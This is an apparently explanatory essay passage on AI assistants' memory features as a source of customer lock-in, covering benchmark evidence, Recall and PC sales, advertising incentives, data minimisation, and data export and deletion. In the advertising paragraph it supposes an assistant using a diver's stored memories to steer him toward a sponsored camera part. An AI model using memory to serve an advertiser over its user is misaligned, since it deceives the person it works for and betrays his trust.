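Companies present memory as a convenience, but it also gives customers a reason to stay. A user who switched to a competitor's assistant would have to repeat every correction she had made, so an assistant that learns about her over her life, as Sam Altman hopes, would become harder to leave each year.

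The available measurements suggest that this hold is weaker than it sounds. In the DyadMem test, user-specific memories helped so little that a competitor with a slightly better model could make up the difference. But people may stay because starting again feels like a chore. Companies could check whether customers with large memory stores cancel less often than similar customers without them.

Memory features haven't obviously helped to sell computers either. Recall was one of the main attractions of Copilot+ PCs, but according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), figures from the 2025 holiday season confirmed that these machines and Windows's AI features had not raised sales of new PCs. Recall had also had a year of bad publicity, so this is weak evidence of how a better-liked memory feature would sell.

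Advertising would give companies a stronger reason to store information about their users. An equipment maker would pay to reach OpenAI's diver, who asks what to buy for his underwater camera. If the assistant recommended a sponsored part that also fitted his camera, he would have trouble telling whether it had used its memory to help him or the seller. None of the cases above shows a company using an assistant's memory this way. But Meta makes nearly all its money from advertising, and a product's new owner can change its privacy policy.

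Critics of this incentive argue for data minimisation, which means collecting only what a service needs and keeping it no longer than necessary. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, made this argument against OpenAI in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, saying that if the company cared so much about its users' privacy, it would not have collected all those chats. But the makers of an assistant with memory can always claim to need more data, using Bell's old argument for keeping everything.

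People can get at least some of their data out. European privacy law lets ChatGPT's users request their records, including memories, as the people who donated their records to Dash and colleagues did, and Limitless offered its users a download. But to move to another assistant, users also need that assistant to be able to read and interpret the file.

If a user exports only her old assistant's summary of her, she carries over the summary's mistakes and loses whatever it left out. Exporting the original conversations lets the new assistant draw its own conclusions. Systems that kept the original words also did better on the memory benchmarks, provided the words were well organised.

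She could also keep the store separate from any one assistant, which would let her change assistants without moving her memories. Context Vault's connection to other companies' tools would allow something like this. But each assistant she connects may keep its own copy of what it reads, and she would have to delete each company's copy separately.

Deletion is harder for users to verify than export, because they can open a downloaded file but can't inspect a company's servers. In the summer of 2025, ChatGPT users deleted chats and saw them disappear while a court order required OpenAI to keep them.
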